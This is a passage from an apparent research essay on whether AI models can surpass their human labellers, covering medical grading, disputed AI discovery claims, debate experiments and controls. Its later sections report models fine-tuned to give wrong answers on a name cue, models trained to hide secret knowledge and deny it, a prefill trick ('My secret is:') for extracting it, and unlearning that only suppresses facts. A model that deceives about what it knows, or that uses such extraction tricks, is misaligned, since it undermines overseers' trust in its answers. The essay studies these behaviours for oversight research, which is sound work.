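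That last figure is reassuring about fairness, because a model's score doesn't depend much on which physician grades it, but it doesn't measure whether the physicians are right. In 1980, physicians would have agreed almost perfectly about what causes ulcers, and they would have been wrong. GPT-4.1 as a grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, so it can replace a physician grader, but it can also make the same mistakes.

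Chance could also account for much of the physicians' overall agreement rate of 77.5%. They judged that replies met the criterion 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its rubrics have no formal link to the medical evidence, so readers can't tell why one item is worth more than another. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the grading more consistent and easier to check. The grading is still circular, though, because guidelines are also consensus statements by the profession. Kaul and Khurshid add that committees rarely update the guidelines, which also leave out many unusual patients.

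Developers still have good reasons to let physicians grade. Most health questions are well within medical knowledge. Physicians know that a feverish two-month-old needs to see a doctor, and a model that has learned this from them is right. Lay graders would miss more errors. Waiting for patients' outcomes can take years, and a developer has to decide soon whether a model is safe to release. Like the raters of the Reddit summaries, physicians can also recognise when an answer is better than the one they would have written.

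Circular grading is therefore good evidence that a model gives answers physicians would approve of, which is most of what a patient wants from it, but it can't show that the model is right where the medical profession is wrong. Kaul and Khurshid point out more broadly that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard even to recognise a model that outperforms every expert.

### Grading by what happens to patients

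Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test medical models on what happened to real patients after treatment. As with the knee X-rays, such outcomes can contain information that no doctor has noticed. The general-purpose medical language models they surveyed were not trained on treatment outcomes. Only some smaller models were, and these process sequences of health-record events instead of language.

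A trial in Kenya shows how different the two kinds of grade can be. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes as they typed (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

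In the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with AI had 74% higher odds of recording a diagnosis the experts judged appropriate, and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the individual officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither comparison shows that AI clearly reduced treatment failure, and they probably differ in direction because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

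OpenAI's January announcement cites an earlier study at the same chain of clinics, in which an AI assistant reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Fewer errors should eventually make patients healthier, but most people who visit these clinics recover anyway, so there are few bad outcomes to prevent. The AI may also have improved the officers' notes more than the care they gave.

The officers didn't always use the AI's advice, either. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. In 71.6% of the cases, the experts thought the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice was not justified.

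Experts also decided which events counted as treatment failures, so the trial relied partly on professional judgement, but the events had happened to patients. Measuring such outcomes requires a large trial. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Deaths and hospital admissions leave less room for judgement, but Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

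## Claims that an AI made a scientific discovery

A new scientific discovery would be better evidence than any exam score that a model had gone beyond what humans had recorded. In three well-known cases since 2025, however, people had already found the answer, or say they had. That alone doesn't show that the AI got the answer from them, because human research groups often reach the same result independently, and an AI could too.

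### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind a large number of hard problems, many of which remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff began posting about what GPT-5 found when they tried it on these problems.

GPT-5 found papers in which other people had already solved ten maths problems, but the claims about this result grew with each post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. After a modest first post, Mark Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open" and reported partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation"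 (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution himself. The researchers admitted their mistake, and most of the original posts are gone.

Bloom alone decided which problems to label "open", and he based the label on what he had read, so a problem could be marked "open" after mathematicians had solved it. GPT-5 found solutions that Bloom didn't know about, which is useful because few people have time to search decades of journals for forgotten solutions. Sellke's wording was compatible with this, but Weil's implied that nobody had known the solutions.

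The mistake was found quickly because GPT-5 answered with references to papers, so anyone could see where the solutions came from. Checking the mathematics would not have exposed it, since Bloom did not say the solutions were wrong. If GPT-5 had written out the same proofs from memory without naming a source, Bloom would have had to recognise them as other people's work.

### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

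Google's AI co-scientist faced a better-designed test, because the people who set the question had found the answer and not yet published it.

The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by hijacking a phage's reproduction. One family of these builds its own heads but has to take its tails from phages. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how this family spreads from one bacterial species to another. Their experiments showed that the heads can pick up tails from different phages, and that a different tail can let their DNA enter a different species.

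The co-scientist consists of several language models that propose, assess and rank hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the experimental result. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, according to a *New Scientist* passage quoted on Slashdot. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that Penadés's team had held back its results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read them.

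The dispute is about what other material the AI system had access to. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* describes a short prompt. Horizons says the system received Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. The *New Scientist* passage, which the forum user brianpeiris reposted at greater length, adds that the material included a 2023 paper by the team. That paper already said that the family "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature".

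In 2023, the team believed that the heads could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that the heads can also pick up tails outside the cell. *New Scientist* suggests that the co-scientist may have got the right answer by overlooking the limitation that had held the team back. Penadés said that everything "was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put them together.

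Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of inference with invented facts, where two experts each held half of the answer. In this case the facts came from the supplied papers, and the model may have added the step that connected them. That step looks fairly short. If the heads use stolen tails, and tails determine which species a phage can enter, then different tails would explain how the heads reach different species.

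The people who prepared the prompt already knew the answer. Suppose the answer requires combining two particular papers. A field with 1,000 relevant papers contains 499,500 possible pairs, but a list of 50 references contains only 1,225, so whoever wrote the list has already ruled out more than 99% of the pairs. An introduction can narrow the search further, because authors usually choose which facts to mention with their own result in mind. None of this is cheating, and Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the test needed the same questions his team had already explored. But a scientist who doesn't yet know the answer can't write such a helpful prompt. Rerunning the test with an introduction written by someone outside the project, or without the 2023 paper, would show how much the prompt contributed.

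Comparing ten years with two days is misleading for a similar reason. Ten years earlier, nobody could have given the co-scientist the 2023 paper, because the team had not yet done the work behind it. The team's ten years also included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right. Without those experiments, nobody would have known whether to believe the top entry in the co-scientist's ranked list.

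Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she urged caution and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper". One successful question is also too few to establish a success rate. Still, the result is decent evidence that a language model can give an answer that was in none of its sources. The answer had not been published, although the Imperial team already knew it.

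### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This was a stronger claim than Google's because nobody at Anthropic said they had known the answer beforehand.

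Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

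One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside one of these genes. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in unusually large phages. Each ART system consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene of unknown function and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what ART does. The report is not yet peer-reviewed.

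Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian article that draws on *The New York Times*, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says the AI found by itself.

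Mestre had also worked with Claude for three years and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He told elDiarioAR that Claude had access to practically everything, including shared laboratory folders and emails with collaborators (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*).

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. If his timeline is right, a human group knew about the system before Claude identified it, so the announcement isn't evidence that a model went beyond what humans knew, even if no information leaked.

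Whether Claude found the system independently is harder to establish. Mestre told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He considers it possible that his material reached the model through training, but thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

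The scientists running the project had relevant knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The report's introduction also mentions that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often sit next to a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that codes for RNA, which is close to a description of ART. If the scientists told the agents to look for this arrangement, they had supplied part of the answer. If they told the agents only to look for something interesting, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considers a real change from asking a model to analyse a given dataset.

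Published papers are another possible source. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in a giant phage called MarsHill, and a non-coding region beside it. elDiarioAR's claim that the model could have known about the system only through Mestre's private drafts is therefore too strong. Diario TI credits Anthropic with recognising the repeats, connecting them with the partner gene and proposing that the three parts belong together.

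Finally, the answer may have come from the DNA itself. The repeats are visible in the sequences, so two groups examining the same data can easily both notice them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the sequences and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

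This is good evidence that the agent could see the pattern without help, but weaker evidence about why it considered the pattern worth reporting. Diario TI reports that the whole search used about 210 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That averages about 1,050 tokens for each of the 200,000 genes, including all reasoning and reports. The agents can't have studied most of the genes closely, so they probably discarded them with simple filters. Prior knowledge from the scientists, the 2021 paper or Mestre's drafts could have influenced those filters or the final choice of 20.

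Anthropic could test whether the model was trained on the drafts with the method Wu and colleagues used on mathematics problems. Mestre would choose passages from his unpublished dissertation, and someone independent would check whether the model could complete them. The model could also be asked about "jumbotrons", the Mestre group's own name for the system. A word-for-word match would be hard to explain without exposure to the text. A failure would be less informative, because a model can learn an idea from a document without being able to reproduce the text.

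### Problems that nobody has solved

In mathematics, researchers can test AI models on questions that have no known answer and still check whether a solution is correct. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported results on FrontierMath Erdős, its set of 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget.

If both solutions are correct and new, the model exceeded the human record twice, even with a success rate of about 3%. Using a fixed set of problems also reveals the failures, which an announcement of successes leaves out. Someone still has to search the literature for each solution because, as with Bloom's website, "open" may mean only that the people who compiled the list hadn't seen one.

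Correctness is easier to establish, especially if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of the proof in this language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n). The program confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) and that 2(m + n) fits the definition of an even number. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any expert finds it convincing, so it provides ground truth that is independent of what the labellers know.

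The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it into Lean, a model can refute it immediately, because 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4. The refutation is valid but has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture, so a mathematician has to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

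Machine checking also can't show that a result is new. If GPT-5 had correctly translated the ten published Erdős solutions into Lean, the proof checker would have accepted all ten.

The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 need different amounts of checking because only some come with machine-checked proofs. For a machine-checked result, readers mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim and that nobody had proved it before. For the rest, they also have to check the argument line by line, and even careful readers can miss a mistake in a long proof. Counting all the manuscripts as discoveries would mix results whose correctness is nearly certain with results that still need refereeing.

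Even a correct and new proof can rely heavily on other people's ideas. A few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. elDiarioAR reports suspicions that the solution was based on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians who were working on the problem. A machine-checked proof would show that the solution is right, but finding out whose ideas it used would require comparing it with the mathematicians' work and knowing what the model had access to.

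### Models that stop at a date

A more systematic test would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery, then ask it the question the discovery answered. If the dates are right, the training data can't contain the answer. People already know the answer, so they can grade the reply without waiting for an experiment. They can also repeat the test for many discoveries and count the failures.

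In 2025 and 2026, several projects trained language models on old text. One of these models, talkie, was trained only on text from before 1931. That text should contain no account of James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932, or of James Watson and Francis Crick's description of the structure of DNA in 1953.

The idea behind a discovery can be older than the discovery itself. Ernest Rutherford suggested in 1920 that atomic nuclei might contain a neutral particle. A model trained on text up to 1930 could propose the neutron because its training text included Rutherford's suggestion, much as the co-scientist had the 2023 paper about stolen tails. For each discovery, the researchers would have to check how much of the answer was already in print.

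Keeping later text out is difficult too. A library may date a book to 1925 although the scanned copy is a 1960 reprint with a new introduction. Editors add footnotes, and websites add summaries to old documents. Even a small share of such text can matter. If 0.01% of a collection of 100 billion words is misdated, it contains 10 million misdated words, or about 100 books' worth. Researchers can check for leaks by asking the model about later wars, presidents and inventions. If it can identify who won the Second World War, its training data includes later text. Passing this check is less conclusive, because the leaked text may cover only chemistry.

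The questions can give away the answer as well. If someone asks a model trained on old text which neutral particle the nucleus contains, they have told it that there is one. A fairer prompt would describe the experimental results that puzzled physicists in 1930 and ask for explanations. The graders should decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer and how many guesses the model gets. Otherwise they may go through hundreds of replies and pick out the one that resembles modern physics.

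Post-training is perhaps the least obvious way for modern knowledge to enter a model trained only on old books. Such a model continues text in the style of those books and doesn't behave like an assistant. The quickest way to change this is to have a modern assistant write example conversations or rate the old model's replies. But the modern assistant was trained on text about neutrons. If it writes the examples, they may include later facts or concepts that didn't exist at the time. If it only rates replies, it may score explanations higher when they turned out to be right, and its scores would then pass on the answer as the physicians' rubrics did.

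How much this matters depends on the topics of the rated material. Ratings of letters and recipes will teach a model little about atomic physics, but ratings of scientific explanations could teach it a lot. One could estimate the effect by giving the model two sets of questions both before and after post-training, one set about things people knew before the cut-off and one about later discoveries. The figures below are invented.

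| | Known before the cut-off | Discovered later |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 40% | 2% |
| After post-training, little sign of a leak | 60% | 3% |
| After post-training, probable leak | 60% | 20% |

In the second row, both scores are one and a half times as high as before, as one would expect if post-training only made the model better at answering questions. In the third row, the score on later discoveries is ten times as high, which better question answering can't easily explain. Developers could also avoid modern models altogether by using material from the period for post-training, such as textbooks with questions and answers. The assistant would probably be clumsier, but its correct answers would be easier to interpret.

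A wrong answer would still be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1931 than a modern model trains on, and models trained on less data usually reason worse about everything. If the model fails to propose the neutron, the discovery may have been beyond what language models can infer from existing text, or this model may have been too weak. A later cut-off allows a stronger model, but leaves fewer discoveries to test and makes it more likely that someone had already published the important pieces.

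## The cases compared, and the controls they call for

In most of the seven cases, researchers left out the comparison that would have tested the most likely source of the extra answers. Some cases have more than one row because their experiments support different claims.

| Case | Strongest claim the result supports | Likeliest source of the gain | Control present | Control missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
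| Chess models trained on weak players' games | Better than each labeller | Scattered blunders that cancel out | No pretraining | A vote among the players |
| Network that models 31 doctors' grades | Probably better than the average labeller | The doctors' pooled grades | Answer key from separate specialists | A vote among the doctors |
| Pain or sex predicted from medical images | Better than experts' reading of the same image | Facts reported by or recorded about patients | Clinics left out of training (knee); second test group (retina) | Independent populations (knee) |
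| Large language models trained on a weaker model's labels | Better than the one labeller | Pretraining | A ceiling model trained on correct answers | Human labellers; new questions |
| Language models trained on their own labels | Better than pooled labellers, on one task | Pretraining | Human annotators; training on the answer key | Texts written after the cut-off date |
| Mathematics models trained with random rewards | None about labellers | Existing skill or memorised problems | Random rewards; recent problems | A test that separates skill from memory |
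| Non-experts with a chat assistant | Better than the people's vote and the AI alone | What each partner already knew | People alone, their vote, the AI alone | An assistant trained without experts' answers |
| Medical assistants | Better than one physician at writing replies | Physicians' feedback and medical text | Replies by unaided physicians | An assistant trained without physicians' labels |
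| Reported discoveries | Beyond the human record, for two maths problems at most | Published papers, hints in the prompt, or inference | An unpublished answer; a fixed list of open problems | A prompt by an outsider; a full search for earlier work |

### Votes, the AI alone and deferral

A pooled-labeller baseline requires every labeller to answer the test questions alone, before anyone sees the model's answers. If researchers want to give reliable labellers more weight, they should set the weights using other questions. When a model beats the labellers' vote, the cancelling out of their scattered errors can't fully explain the result. The model's extra knowledge could have come from pretraining text, expert labels, leaked questions or a labeller whose correct answer was outvoted.

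Letting the labellers confer can lose correct answers, though it may seem fairer because people can combine what they know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied panels of judges who had read a debate between two AI models, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with a wrong answer did, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. It's therefore worth holding a vote both before and after the discussion.

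A human-plus-AI score also needs a comparison with the AI alone at its best setting. Researchers give the AI the full question and all the options, let it write out its reasoning, and choose the prompt and the number of attempts on a separate set of questions. The AI gets the same tools it has when working with people. If it does as well as the pair, the pair's score can be explained without any knowledge from the human. A poor setting exaggerates the pair's lead over the AI alone, and on MMLU it nearly doubled that lead. This comparison doesn't show where the AI got its own answers.

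Researchers also need a deferral baseline, because a pair can beat the AI alone by combining what each partner knows. With answers to individual questions, they can calculate this baseline without assuming that the partners' mistakes are unrelated. They ask people to answer alone and state their confidence, keep the answers above a confidence cutoff chosen beforehand, and use the AI's answers for the rest. Suppose people are confident about 40 of 100 questions and get 36 of those right, while the AI gets 33 of the other 60 right, for a deferral score of 69. If a comparable group scores 75 with the AI's help, deferral doesn't explain the extra six points, but something else could, such as careful cross-examination. The AI may still have learned its share of the answers from experts.

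### Shuffled labels

To test what a set of labels contributed, researchers retrain the model on the same questions with the same settings, but shuffle the labels among the questions. Shuffling keeps the share of "yes" and "no" answers the same, which assigning labels by coin toss might not. They repeat this with several shuffles because a single run's score can rise or fall by chance. Any gain that remains did not come from the match between questions and labels, but could reflect either skill or memory. If the gain disappears, the original labels could have either taught the model something new or elicited what it already knew.

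The same idea works for methods that don't retrain the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* compares its methods with a prompt whose worked examples carry random labels, and with a classifier that reads the network's internal activity using random weights. A random classifier can score surprisingly well because researchers often use an answer key to decide which of its two outputs means "true". If it is right 40% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 60% of the time. The random baseline must get the same help as the real method, or the method will get credit for information that came from the key.

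### Expert labels, new questions and outside ground truth

Usually only the developer can train an assistant without expert labels. The developer must remove the experts' answers and ratings and everything made from them, such as reward models, rubric scores and example replies by an earlier assistant that experts helped to train. It then repeats the rest of post-training and gives the new assistant to comparable participants. Any gain that remains did not need expert labels in post-training, though it may have come from textbooks in the pretraining data.

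Leaked test questions are easier to rule out. Researchers switch off web search and write new questions after the model's cut-off date, meaning the latest date at which any data entered pretraining or post-training. But a new question can ask about an old fact. If a physician writes a question today about a drug interaction that has been in textbooks since 1990, the model may well have memorised the answer from a textbook. To rule this out too, researchers need questions whose answers weren't known until after the cut-off, such as the result of a clinical trial that ended after that date. The model can then only infer or guess the answer.

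Researchers can control for mistakes that the trainers and graders share by using ground truth from outside the labelling profession. Suppose physicians' consensus is wrong about 10 of 100 cases. Graded against the consensus, a model that copies physicians scores 100 and a model that is always right scores 90. Graded against what happened to the patients, the copying model scores 90 and the other scores 100. Researchers decide beforehand which outcome, experiment or proof will settle each question, and have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers record it. They still have to check that the model didn't rely on an irrelevant clue, such as which clinic took an X-ray. They also can't learn from an independent answer key whether anyone already knew the answer.

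### A story that the judge cannot read

Researchers use all of these controls to work out where an answer came from after the model has given it. They can also plant the knowledge themselves, so that they know from the start who has it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY, the same collection of reading questions that Bowman and colleagues had used. They gave a science-fiction story to two copies of a language model and had them argue for opposite answers to a question about it. After three rounds, a judge who had never seen the story read the arguments and chose an answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

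For comparison, they tried "consultancy", in which a single model that has read the story argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The model defends the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% | 92.5% |

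(The 89% comes from an earlier experiment. Khan and colleagues consider it a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.)

The first row shows how judges did without help. It also checks for contamination, since the stories are on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and a model could have read them in pretraining. The model judge scored 48%, about what guessing gives, so there is no sign that it recognised them. The human judges scored 60%, presumably because some wrong answers sounded implausible even without the story.

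Deferral can't explain the debate result, because the two debaters disagree. By the usual correction for guessing, a human judge who scores 60% on two-option questions knows 20% of the answers. Following a randomly chosen debater on the rest would leave the score at 60%, so the other 28 points must have come from the story, through the debaters' arguments. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%.

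Khan and colleagues also kept the answer key out of steps where it is often used. They selected human judges by how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their choices, and gave them no feedback during the test phase. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated several arguments and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would find most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

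This experiment is strong evidence that a judge can extract knowledge from models that have it, which is different from producing new knowledge. The language-model judge did much better when it could read the story itself. The debaters differed from the judge only in what they had read, whereas a future model may be better at reasoning, an advantage that experimenters can't create by hiding a passage from the judge. The method also needs verified quotations, because without them a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, so deceptive models might behave differently.

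### Debate without a hidden passage

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reuses the hidden-story design. Carro and colleagues dropped that design and instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true and a false statement. Each human judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the researchers could measure each judge's prior knowledge of the question.

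Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates evidently corrected some false beliefs but didn't make the judges reliable. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically reliable.

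In debates without a hidden passage, some language-model judges could answer most questions correctly before the debate began. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Recording judges' beliefs beforehand shows what they already knew, but not where the debaters' facts came from. Here, the source was presumably text written by experts.

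A debate can also fail because the debaters have no knowledge to pass on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model answers problems in code and logic, a second criticises the answers, and a weaker model judges them. A program checks who was right, so the ground truth doesn't depend on experts. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Researchers can measure both conditions beforehand, which would help them interpret a debate that has no effect.

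### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when the name was "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the wrong rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The model is therefore trained to accept 314 + 521 = 835 when the prompt contains "Alice" and 314 + 521 = 935 when it contains "Bob". They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

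They then tried to recover the truth from the network's internal activity while it was giving Bob's answers. They used a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in one layer of the network by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · h

Here h is the layer's activity, w is the list of weights, and a high score s means "true". The researchers set the weights using Alice's prompts, where a probe can do well by tracking either the truth or what the model is about to output. Bob's prompts separate the two, because a probe that tracks the output will repeat Bob's mistakes.

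The hardest test trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. So the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

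Mallen and colleagues report 75%, calculated from unrounded figures. The probe recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those used for training. Probes on the middle layers tracked the truth best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

A model can therefore represent the right answer while it gives the wrong one. But the result partly depends on how the researchers planted the mistakes. The best method recovered 69% after they fine-tuned all of a model's weights and 76% after they added a small set of new ones. When they varied the wording of the questions for one model, average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41%. The researchers had also recently fine-tuned the models on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find than in an ordinary model.

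Experimenters also need to check that the planting worked. In the questions about capitals and authors, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap was close to zero and dividing by it gave meaningless figures, some far below −100%.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) checked whether their models' knowledge came from fine-tuning. They trained one model on 300 conversations that hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever containing it. Another learned the user's gender from 500 examples whose advice suited only a man or only a woman. Both models also learned to deny what they knew. The researchers compared each trained model with the original model, with and without the secret stated in the prompt. The trained models scored almost as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the secret, so they had learned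 the secrets. Without the secret in the prompt, the original model scored at or near chance, which shows that the trained models learned the secrets from fine-tuning.

The secret word is also a small, clear example of inference, since it appeared in none of the conversations. The researchers had checked that the hints were enough to identify the word, so the inference was a short one. To test how well they could extract the secrets, they gave another model various kinds of evidence and had it guess. One of the most effective techniques was to start the reply of the model that had learned the secret with "My secret is:".

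Nobody seems to have combined planted facts with the sandwiching experiments, but it would be a natural next step. Researchers could invent a drug interaction, train it into a medical assistant, and ask non-experts to discover it by questioning the assistant. If they succeeded, the fact must have come from the assistant, because it exists nowhere else. This would measure how well non-experts can extract knowledge from the assistant, but not how much of their score on ordinary questions came from experts.

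### The held-out-facts test

Planting works when researchers control the model's original training. If the model is already trained, they can train it further on some facts and check whether unrelated facts also appear in its answers. The further training can't have taught the model those unrelated facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed this test to check "unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. They wanted to know whether such methods delete facts or merely stop the model from stating them. The procedure is as follows:

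1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from each other, such as the years in which different historical events happened.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, a total of 628.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help a model date an unrelated battle. If retraining an unlearned model on the founding date also brings back the date of the battle, that date was still in the model. Deeb and Roger measured this with a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method they tested that left the model's other knowledge largely intact.

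The recovery rate needs a baseline, because guessing on four-option questions already gives 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 38%. Deeb and Roger therefore also retrained a model that had never seen the facts, which were randomly generated birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, not much above guessing, so learning some birthdays hardly helped it with the others.

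In the medical example, the company could train its model on the nine people's labels for questions about the heart and test it on unrelated facts about the kidneys. If its kidney score rose from 50% to 70%, the model could not have learned the kidney answers from the heart labels. But it could have learned general test-taking habits from them, such as answering "no" more often. To check for this, the company would need to give the same training to a model known to lack the kidney facts. It still would not know whether the answers came from pretraining text, expert labels or a leaked test.

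Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on data unrelated to the removed knowledge almost completely restored the model's performance. Simply rewording the "unlearned" questions or putting five worked examples in the prompt could also raise accuracy on them more than tenfold.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret because, if a model stores or suppresses each fact separately, bringing back some facts may not bring back others. Deeb and Roger tested a model they had trained to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. This is encouraging, but they can't say whether it holds for facts that a model hides for other reasons.

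They also found that two of the three unlearning methods seemed to remove birthdays the model had learned in fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35%, but failed on pretrained facts. Facts planted by fine-tuning may therefore be more superficial than facts learned in pretraining, which matters for every experiment with planted knowledge. The test also suits facts better than skills. Someone who learns to solve half of a set of programming problems will probably get better at the other half, so success on held-out problems wouldn't show that the skill was already there.

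### Tracing answers to training documents
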